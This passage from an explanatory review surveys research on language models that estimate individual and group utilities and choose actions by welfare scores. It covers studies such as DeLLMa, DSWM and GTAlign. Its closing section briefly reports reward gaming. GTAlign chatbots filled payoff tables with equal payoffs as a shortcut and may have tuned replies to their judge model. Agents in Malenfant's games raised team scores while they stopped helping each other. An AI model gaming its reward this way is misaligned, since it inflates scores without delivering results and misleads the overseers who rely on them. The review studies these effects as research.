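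Models also differ from each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' answers to over 300,000 requests generated to set two values against each other, such as following a task and serving a business's interests. At least two models disagreed substantially in more than 220,000 cases, and most models diverged in more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke conflicts, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary requests would do so. But the results suggest that an operator who switches models may get a different trade-off from the same prompt.

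A long written rule doesn't remove the ambiguity either. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published guidelines, each pair of judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and many disagreements came from different readings of the text.

An operator with records of how the ten users settled earlier conflicts can check whether the model's choices match theirs, and may then reasonably leave λ unstated. If the operator has no such records, stating λ has the advantage of letting the users see it and object to it.

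## Comparisons with the people whose utility is estimated

An operator can ask Dana how much she would mind waiting until night, ask the other nine users how much her waiting would help them, and compare their answers with the model's scores. Most comparisons of this kind concern written statements, chatbot replies or the division of goods, not an agent's actions. But they test whether a model's estimate of someone's utility matches what that person says or does, which an operator needs to know.

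### A score for each person and a formula for the group

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an early system that estimates each group member's utility separately. People in Britain, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on. A reward model took one person's opinion and one candidate as input and estimated how strongly that person would agree. A welfare function combined the estimates for each candidate, and the group saw the candidate with the highest result.

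The welfare function has an adjustable aversion to inequality, α:

W = [(1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α)),

where uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i and n is the number of people. At α = 0 this is the average, which picks the same candidate as the sum. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, its limit takes over: the nth root of the product. As α grows without bound, W approaches the lowest individual score. The sum, the product and the minimum are therefore three settings of one formula.

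Suppose again that one action gives three users utilities of 9, 8 and 1, and another gives each of them a 5.

| α | W for (9, 8, 1) | W for (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 6.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 1 (product) | 4.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 5 |
| no limit (minimum) | 1 | 5 |

The choice switches at an α of about 0.6. An operator who scores each user separately has to choose α as well as λ.

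Participants then rated the statements on a seven-point scale. They preferred the system's statements to those of a model that was only prompted in more than 70 percent of comparisons. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65 percent of the time, although the members had not been trying to write something everyone could accept.

A better test of the scores compares the full system, which chose among 16 statements by predicted agreement, with a version that showed the group a single statement from the same writing model. Choosing raised people's ratings measurably, but by much less than the earlier step of training the writing model on good examples. The predictions were at least partly about particular people. When the system silently left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of the people it had included,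 while ratings of writing quality hardly differed.

Changing the welfare function had no reliable effect. Bakker and colleagues chose statements by the average, the product or the minimum, and then computed all three from people's actual ratings. No function produced statements that did best by its own standard. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for the highest average had a higher minimum than those chosen for the highest minimum. The researchers suggest that a statement with a high average already pleases the dissenters, so all three functions favour similar statements.

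The reward model's training may be another reason. Each training example was a pair of statements rated by one person, and the model learned to predict which of the two that person preferred. Adding 3 to all its scores for one person on one question would not change those predictions, so the training gives no direct information about which member is worst off. Such a shift can change which statement is chosen by the minimum or the product, though not by the average. Bakker and colleagues say they assumed comparability between people for simplicity.

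### How close the individual predictions come

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues developed the approach into a system called the Habermas Machine. It writes a statement from the members' opinions, collects their critiques and revises the statement. It replaces the welfare function with a voting rule that uses only rankings of the candidates, so the scores no longer need a common unit. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions.

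These results evaluate the whole system, so a clear, balanced statement could win even if the predictions about individual members were poor. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tested such predictions directly. A hundred US residents described their views on abortion policy at length. They also rated how well each of five statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained their ratings. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their ratings of the other four statements.

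The average error over 500 predictions was 0.93 points. Fish and colleagues also checked how often two predictions were in the right order, leaving out pairs with equal true ratings.

| Pairs compared | Right order |
|---|---|
| All | 86.7% |
| Two statements, same person | 87.4% |
| Two people, same statement | 83.3% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The result for two statements and one person is the most relevant to private scoring, which depends on judging which of two options suits Dana better. Most of the mistakes involved ratings only one step apart.

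An error of 0.93 on a scale with six steps corresponds to about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On the shared machine, Dana's private scores for the full job and half of it are only 2 points apart. Averaging can't reduce the error in a private score, which depends on one person, but it can make a group score much more accurate than the individual predictions behind it. If the errors for ten users are independent, averaging their predictions makes the typical error about a third as large.

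Fish and colleagues used the predictions to select five statements that together represent the population. Their method depends only on the order of the predicted ratings, so unlike the formula for V, it would still work if the spacing between them were wrong. In a new sample of 100 people, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

### One person's scores and other people's

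GPT-4o had a lot of information about each participant in that study, but an operator may tell the model only that Dana is a user with a computing job. The model then has to estimate what such a job is worth to a typical user. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, which introduced the TradeoffBench tests, includes an audit that measures what can go wrong when other people's judgements replace a person's own.

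The audit uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two chatbot replies. Each person judges which reply is more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and then gives an overall verdict. The researchers used no language model. They applied a fixed rule to each person's three judgements, under which a reply wins only if no criterion favours the other, and then compared the result with that person's overall verdict.

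| Criterion scores given to the rule | Verdicts against the person's own | Share of 2,707 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 16 | 0.6% |
| Average of the other three people's | 780 | 28.8% |

The rule, the comparisons and the overall verdicts were the same in both rows. Averaging did not cause the difference, because using one other person's scores produced a similar gap of 29.4 percentage points on 2,175 comparisons. For 73 of the 80 raters, their own scores led to fewer errors than their peers' average scores, and for the other seven the two did equally well.

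The 0.6 percent may be too low because, as with the HUMAINE ratings, people may have adjusted their judgements on the criteria to fit their overall impression. But this doesn't explain the 28.8 percent, which shows how poorly other people's judgements can predict an individual's verdict.

So if users differ as much as these raters did, even a model that estimated the typical user's scores perfectly could choose against a particular user's preference more than a quarter of the time. Users may differ more or less about a delayed job than about chatbot replies. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the model Dana's deadline and her ratings of earlier outcomes, or by asking her. For the group score, the operator may want an average over the users.

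Models' judgements of the criteria can also differ from people's when the people agree with each other. In 23 pairs of replies, all four raters agreed on every criterion, but some criteria favoured one reply and some the other, so the rule gave no winner. GPT-6.1-sol applied the same rule to its own judgements and picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. It followed the rule correctly each time, but judged the criteria differently from all four raters.

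### Predicting play from six choices

Another way to describe a person to a model is to show it choices the person has already made. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used six choices about sharing points with a stranger. Each choice has nine options. In one of them, for example, the options run from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 and 100. Psychologists summarize the six choices as an angle called social value orientation:

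angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)).

A person who always takes the most points for themselves, and breaks the one tie in the other person's favour, averages 92.5 points for themselves and 55.8 for the other, which gives an angle of about 8 degrees. Someone who always picks the most equal option averages 82.2 and 74.7, which gives about 37 degrees. In the human sample, 9 percent had an angle that rounds to 8 degrees and 14 percent had one that rounds to 37.

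The model then played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The player who ends it gets three quarters of a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If the players pass on all six turns, each gets nothing in one version and half the pot in the other. A selfish player who expects the other to be selfish too should end the game on the first turn in both versions.

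A player who values the other's payoff may pass. Ending the game on the first turn gives 30 points to the first player and 10 to the second. If the first player passes and the second then ends the game, the first gets 20 and the second gets 60. If the first player gives their own payoff a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of λ, these outcomes are worth 30 + 10λ and 20 + 60λ, so passing is better when λ is above 0.2. By the same calculation, the threshold is 0.43 on the second turn and 0.56 on the third. A player with a fixed λ may therefore pass at first and end the game later.

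Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the six choices made by each of 56 types of person in the human sample, asked how they would play, and weighted the answers by how common each type was. They then compared the result with how often people ended the game on each turn. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that ends with an equal split. Models generally passed more often when the person in the prompt was more generous, as people in the original experiment did.

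The remaining error was large. In the version that ends with nothing, a program that tossed a coin on every turn matched people's behaviour more closely than six of the eight models did. In the other version, GPT-5.4 Mini gave the best match, with a gap of about 0.1, even though it had mostly failed a test of understanding the game. The prompt also stated the angle and a label for the person's social preferences, and told the model that the choices in the game should reflect them, so some of the improvement may come from the label.

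These comparisons don't test whether a model predicts how a particular person plays. Suppose one person always ends the game at once and another always passes, and the model predicts the reverse. Its average prediction is exactly right, but both individual predictions are wrong. The original experiment measured each person's orientation and play, so researchers could compare each prediction with how that person played.

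The models' own orientation was not a useful substitute because it did not explain how they played by default, and it changed with the order of the options and the wording of the question. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 chose self-interestedly for itself but predicted that a participant would choose generously.

### Dividing goods fairly

The word "fair" in a scoring rule could mean several things, and people and models may interpret it differently. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates this with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

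| First person gets | Second person gets | Utilities | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| third good | first good | 35, 35 | perfect equality |
| first good | second and third | 45, 65 | highest minimum |
| first and third | second good | 80, 40 | highest sum |

Perfect equality wastes a good here and leaves both people worse off than the division with the highest minimum.

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models ten similar problems from a 2007 experiment with people, and asked each model 100 times for the fairest division. The table shows how often people and models proposed the perfectly equal division in two of the problems. The last row shows how often the models picked the equal division in a set of five problems where they chose from a list of four or five divisions.

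| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a division of goods | 32.6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Propose a division of goods and money | 55.1% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Choose from a list | not tested | over 60% in each | over 70% in all but one | under 2% | under 1% |

The last row is the closest to scoring actions, because a list of divisions is a candidate set. GPT-4o and Claude almost never proposed the equal division but usually chose it from a list. Their explanations suggest that this is because they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces an equal division, and often made mistakes in comparing values. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what they would rate as fair than their proposals are.

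Hosseini and Khanna regard those choices as closer to human preferences, but the models may favor equal division more than people do. In the goods-only problem in the table, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal division more than 80 percent of the time, while only a third of people proposed it. People might also choose it more often if they picked from a list, so a fair comparison would give them the same list as the models. These models are from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

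When people have already stated their values as numbers, a program can divide the goods. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Don’t Try This at Home*, tested models from the same period on 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website where users divide 1,000 points among the goods to show what each is worth to them. An algorithm that maximizes the product of the users' utilities did better than every model on all the main measures of fairness and efficiency. Naming a specific goal in the prompt, such as the highest total or the highest product, changed the models' divisions only slightly. Cookson and colleagues did not ask the users which division they found fairer, so the result concerns calculation rather than agreement with people.

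### What a matching rating leaves open

A model can predict the average utility correctly and still make large errors about individuals, and the welfare function determines how much harm those errors do. Suppose waiting until night is worth 9 to five users and 1 to the other five, but the model predicts 5 for everyone. Running half the job now is worth 4 to all ten, and the model predicts this correctly. The predicted average for waiting is right, so an agent that maximizes the average correctly chooses to wait. An agent that maximizes the minimum also chooses to wait, because the predicted minimum is 5 for waiting and 4 for running half the job, but the true minimum for waiting is 1.

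People's ratings are also an imperfect standard. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and only 69 percent of participants in the evaluations were consistent enough to pass a reliability check. No model can match a person's ratings more closely than those ratings match each other. Bakker and colleagues also note that their system's statements received more top marks for quality, so people may have agreed with some of them because they were well written.

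The system that predicts a rating can also change it. Participants in the Habermas Machine study often updated their views during the process, so someone who endorsed the final statement may have already held that view or been persuaded by the statement. Similarly, if an operator tells Dana that waiting scored high and then asks what she thinks, she could agree because the score persuaded her.

Even a stable, independent rating does not measure welfare. Dana may rate waiting highly because she doesn't know that the night backup will delay her job, and a model that predicts her rating perfectly will repeat her mistake. Asking her again the next morning would reveal the mistake, but not whether her 8 represents as much benefit as another user's 8.

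## Trials of complete systems that choose by score

A score can match what Dana says she wants and still lead to a worse action than the model would have taken without scoring. The evidence so far is mixed. The tool-use controller that scored every step did worse than the older method ReAct, but in the simulated health programme a formula applied to scores did better than a model's own choice. A fair test runs the same model with and without scoring and measures the results independently of the scores.

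### Choosing crops and stocks

DeLLMa, an early example from 2024, fits utilities to a model's rankings and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If a farmer asks which of several fruits to plant, the model lists unknown factors, such as next year's weather, and rates how likely each possible value is, in words from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns the words into probabilities and draws random combinations of values, treating the factors as independent. It then pairs every combination with every fruit, and the model ranks the pairs. All the fruits are therefore compared under the same set of conditions, so none can win just because the program drew better conditions for it.

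Liu and colleagues tested the system on past data. For farming, the model received a September 2021 US government report on the fruit market, and the right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. For finance, it received 24 months of prices and picked one stock to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December. Every combination of two or more of the seven fruits, or of the seven stocks, was a separate problem, giving 120 problems of each kind.

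| Task | DeLLMa | o1-preview, asked directly | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 73.3% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Stocks | 64.2% | 35.0% | 30% |

DeLLMa's figures are for its best settings. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, hardly did better than chance.

The paper's headline gain of "up to 40%" is DeLLMa's best case against three simpler ways of prompting a model: asking directly, taking a majority vote over repeated answers, and having the model write down the unknown factors and their likelihoods before it decides. The advantage was largest when the list of actions was long. The simpler methods were weak baselines, and on long lists they often did worse than random picks because the models tended to repeat the optimism or pessimism of the text they were given.

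The 120 problems are also less independent than they look, because they all depend on how seven fruits did in one year, or seven stocks in one month. The best fruit appears in 63 of the 120 lists, so a method that always picked it when it was listed would score at least 52.5 percent, even with no information about the other six.

The forecasts contributed little. In a smaller run with GPT-4, treating all values of each factor as equally likely lowered accuracy by only two problems, from 60.0 to 58.3 percent. Most of the benefit may have come from making the model compare actions in specific situations. Liu and colleagues also ranked pairs themselves, and agreed with GPT-4 on 70.4 percent of them and with each other on 77.5 percent.

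*PlanU* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested DeLLMa with a small model on a block-stacking task in which moves can fail. DeLLMa did better than two common reasoning methods on two-step tasks, but its performance fell sharply on longer ones. DeLLMa treats a whole plan as one decision and can't respond to what happens along the way. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) trains the model itself to apply a stated utility to its own probability estimate.

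### Predicting how others will respond

Pham and colleagues' Distributional Social World Model (DSWM) makes a new decision at every turn of a conversation. To train its predictor, they saved many points in simulated conversations, took the same action 50 times from each point and recorded the responses. They grouped similar responses and noted how often each group occurred and how the conversations in it turned out. They then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to predict these groups, their probabilities and their average outcomes.

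At each turn, the acting model proposes up to four actions, and the predictor describes up to four kinds of response to each. A program removes any action whose predicted penalty on a constraint, such as privacy, is more than 0.02 above the lowest, along with any action that another beats. The acting model then sees the utilities of the remaining actions and the two most likely responses to each, and chooses one action.

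In one of five test environments, customers negotiate with restaurants and home contractors. The simulation computes the customer's utility from the deal, so no model judges the result. The figures are averages over three acting models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and five training runs.

| How the agent chooses | Customer's utility |
|---|---|
| Acts alone, without comparing candidates | 180 |
| Chooses among its own candidates, without predictions | 195 |
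| Sees directly predicted expected values | 209 |
| Sees averages over 30 sampled futures | 256 |
| Full system | 273 |

The full system raised the customer's utility by about half, a gain of 93 points. Proposing several actions and picking one added 15 of those points, and scoring each action with a directly predicted value added another 13. Most of the gain therefore required more than scoring each candidate.

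The full system did better mainly because its expected values were more accurate. When Pham and colleagues hid the descriptions of responses and showed the acting model only these values, the customer's utility was still 273. The values had a typical error of 0.127 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.171 for values predicted directly. Predicting the possible responses separately seems to produce a more accurate average than predicting the average directly. The full system's predictor also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, but without it the customer's utility was still 261.

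In another environment, the same approach used about 800 tokens to evaluate a candidate, compared with about 13,000 for sampling 30 futures.

### Letting the highest score decide

Pham and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. The other environments were role-play with private goals, scenes adapted from film and television, mediation between several parties, and a task in which agents share information but must keep some of it private.

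| Version | Customer's utility | Role-play goal (0–10) | Scene goal (0–1) | Change in consensus | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 272.8 | 8.21 | 0.72 | 0.063 | 0.251 |
| All responses equally likely | 254.6 | 8.16 | 0.68 | 0.055 | 0.230 |
| Only the likeliest response | 243.9 | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.053 | 0.219 |
| No filters | 263.2 | 8.09 | 0.70 | 0.059 | 0.221 |
| Highest utility chosen automatically | 272.8 | 7.96 | 0.69 | 0.057 | 0.239 |

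The seller needs the predicted probabilities to choose correctly between a $90 offer, worth $54 on average, and an $80 offer, worth $72. A seller who considers only the most likely response expects either offer to be accepted, so $90 looks better. It also looks better if the seller treats acceptance and rejection as equally likely, because the offers are then worth $45 and $40.

In the negotiation, automatically choosing the action with the highest utility made no difference, because the filters already keep only the action with the highest predicted payoff, or several if they tie. Without the filters, the acting model could pick an action with a lower predicted payoff, and the customer's utility fell to 263.

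In the other four environments, the average result was better when the acting model made the final choice, although the confidence interval for the film and television scenes included zero. Part of this difference may come from how Pham and colleagues measured success. In the role-play, the combined utility gave equal weight to seven ratings, including relationships and social rules, but the table reports only the goal rating. An agent that maximizes the combined utility can be expected to sometimes lower the goal rating to raise the others. The information-sharing task is a better test because the utility and the reported result use the same kind of formula. The model's choice still had an advantage of 0.012 there (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.023).

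A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the results in the last four columns. One of the researchers rated 100 conversations from each of these environments, and those ratings correlated with the model's scores at between 0.68 and 0.76. An acting model might do well with such a judge partly because it chooses messages that language models in particular rate highly. The film and television scenes also had questions with known answers. The full system got 88 percent of these right, while a method that predicts a single next state and then revises the action got 95 percent.

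In mediation, poor predictions can be worse than none. The change in consensus was 0.058 when the model acted alone and 0.062 when it chose among its own candidates without predictions. The change fell to about 0.045 when the model used a single predicted response or directly predicted values. The full system reached 0.063, hardly more than choosing without predictions. The predictor was not trained on the mediation environment, which is also the closest to scoring actions for a group.

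The negotiation, by contrast, tests only private utility, the payoff of the party the agent represents. The published results give the customer's utility only for agents that act for the customer, and they don't show what the businesses earned in the same conversations. Some of the customer's gain may have come at the businesses' expense, and some from deals that would otherwise have failed. All the other parties were language models, so we don't know how well the predictions would work with people.

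### Rewarding a sum or a product

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a chatbot using scores for both the user and the chatbot itself. Before it replies, the chatbot writes down payoffs for both in six cases, which combine its three options (answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or do both) with two kinds of user question (vague or detailed). It then picks the strategy with the highest joint payoff and writes the reply.

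During training, a program scores each reply for both parties:

U = 0.5 × answer quality + 0.2 × suitable length + 0.3 × short reasoning

L = 0.4 × answer quality + 0.2 × suitable length + 0.2 × correct format + 0.2 × quality of the payoff table

The reward is √(U·L), where U is the user's score and L is called the model's welfare. L is actually a score for a list of properties that the designers want. The reward is a Cobb–Douglas function and ranks outcomes the same way as the product of the two scores. If either score is zero, the reward is zero.

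The researchers also trained versions on U alone, on L alone and on an equally weighted sum. These are the results on writing tasks:

| Reward used in training | U | L | U + L | √(U·L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U only | 0.472 | 0.664 | 1.136 | 0.558 |
| L only | 0.261 | 0.839 | 1.100 | 0.464 |
| Sum | 0.397 | 0.780 | 1.177 | 0.554 |
| Product | 0.465 | 0.753 | 1.218 | 0.590 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the product gives the highest social welfare, but they measure social welfare by the product itself. The sum, U + L, is a stricter test. The version trained on the product scores highest on that too, ahead of the version trained on the sum, both here and on the other three test sets. Bakker and colleagues found a similar result when they selected statements with different welfare functions.

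So the product may simply have been easier to learn from. When U is 0.4 and L is 0.8, a small gain in U raises √(U·L) by twice as much as an equal gain in L, so training favors raising the lower score, whereas the sum rewards both gains equally. The published comparison gives no measure of variation between training runs, so some of the difference could also be chance.

On mathematics problems with known answers, the version trained on the product got 50 percent right and the one trained on the sum got 42 percent. On a different set of 272 problems, the figures were 36.5 and 35.3 percent, a difference of about three problems. In a user study, three people gave the product version an average rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the model before reinforcement learning. They did not rate the version trained on the sum, so the study doesn't show which welfare function people prefer.

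An operator can also use a program to stop the chatbot after it has written the payoff table, change some payoffs and let it continue. In one example, subtracting a penalty for long conversations from the user's payoffs changed the reply from a clarifying question to a direct answer. But the chatbot itself still had to find the best strategies in the table, a step that ordinary code would do without mistakes. An LLM judge found that the chatbot did it correctly in 90 to 96 percent of cases.

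The published prompts don't always match the stated method. The paper defines joint welfare as the product of the payoffs, but the prompt has the chatbot maximize their sum. The prompt also allows payoffs from −5 to 5, and a product doesn't work for negative payoffs, since two payoffs of −3 have the same product as two payoffs of 3. Under another prompt, the judge should prefer a safe alternative to a plain refusal when a request is harmful, but the alternative earns 0.5 points and the refusal 1. An appendix reverses these scores. The trained chatbot offered a safe alternative for 98 percent of harmful requests, so the training may have used the scores from the appendix.

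### Ranking what each agent does for the team

A team's result alone doesn't show which agent was responsible for it. If one agent clears space on a shared disk while another fills it, the team's score may not change. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge each agent separately.

The model compares the situation before and after a step, as seen by one agent, and judges whether that agent's action helped the team. It is told to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. As in team reasoning, this gives each agent a reason to do its part of the best joint plan instead of waiting to see what the other does.

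A program uses many such comparisons to fit a function σ that scores situations for each agent. The agent's reward for a step is

r = σ(situation after) − σ(situation before).

If the language model gives contradictory answers about two situations, their scores end up close together and the reward is near zero. An uncertain judgement therefore has little effect on training. The model only helps to create the rewards, so the trained agents can act without it.

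Lin and colleagues tested this in three simulations. In the first, two agents have to press separate switches to open a door. In the second, one agent clears rubble so that another can reach injured people. In the third, five pistons work together to move a ball. With rankings from GPT-4o, agents learned the best possible behaviour in the door and rubble tasks, and did so faster than agents trained by standard methods with rewards for the whole team. Two of the standard methods improved after several hundred thousand more training steps, so at least part of the advantage is speed. In the piston task, GPT-4o had difficulty with the physics, and agents learned more slowly from its rankings than from those of smaller models.

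The simulations measured success directly, so these results don't depend on a language model's rating of the outcome. However, each learning curve averages only three runs.

The researchers also reversed some correct rankings at random to test how many errors the method can tolerate. In the door task, agents learned nothing useful when 30 percent of the rankings were wrong and the program had one ranking for each pair of situations. With four rankings per pair, some agents learned useful behaviour. If errors are independent, four answers that are each right 70 percent of the time have a correct majority in 65 percent of cases, a tie in 26 percent and a wrong majority in 8 percent. A tie does little harm because the reward is then close to zero.

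Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't remove its systematic errors. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4o's rankings for the rubble task with a fixed ranking rule, which always sent the agent to rubble that blocked a path. This was sometimes inefficient, for instance when the agent was next to a piece that wasn't blocking a path and would have to come back for it. Agents trained on this rule learned slightly more slowly than those trained on GPT-4o's rankings.

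### When the score rises but the result does not

A system that maximizes a score may find ways to raise it without improving the result. In Malenfant's games, for example, rewritten prompts raised team success while the agents stopped helping each other.

The chatbots in *GTAlign* show a similar effect. On general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous, the version trained only on L had a higher L than the version trained on the product (0.877 compared with 0.816). But it scored slightly lower on answer quality (0.907 compared with 0.923), and its output was about three times as long. Qwen3-32B judged replies in both training and testing, so even an improvement in answer quality could partly reflect training to suit that judge.

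During training, the chatbots also took a shortcut by filling some payoff tables with equal payoffs for the user and the chatbot in every situation. Such a table has the right format but contains no conflict of interest to balance. Zhu and colleagues therefore penalized equal payoffs. This removes the shortcut but may also discourage accurate tables, because two parties sometimes do benefit equally.

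In DSWM, better predictions improved most results but not all. The final stage of training made the predictor more accurate and raised the overall information-sharing score from 0.217 to 0.251. But the rate of critical privacy violations also rose, from 22.8 to 24.5 percent, although the filter was supposed to protect privacy. The filter only compares candidates with each other, so it can't prevent a violation if every proposed action carries a high risk.

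A system that picks the highest of several predictions is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Pham and colleagues did not report how much the winning predictions overestimated utility, but they measured how much an agent loses by following them. They simulated each candidate another 50 times and compared the action predicted to be best with the one that did best. The average loss in three environments was 0.054 to 0.064 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.068 to 0.086 for directly predicted values.

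DeLLMa, DSWM, *GTAlign* and the team-training method were all tested on past data, test questions or simulations, not in agents doing real work. None of them scored each action separately for the agent and the group, then combined the two scores with a stated λ. Their results show that scoring can improve decisions, but not how well an agent on the shared machine would balance Dana's interests against those of the other nine people.
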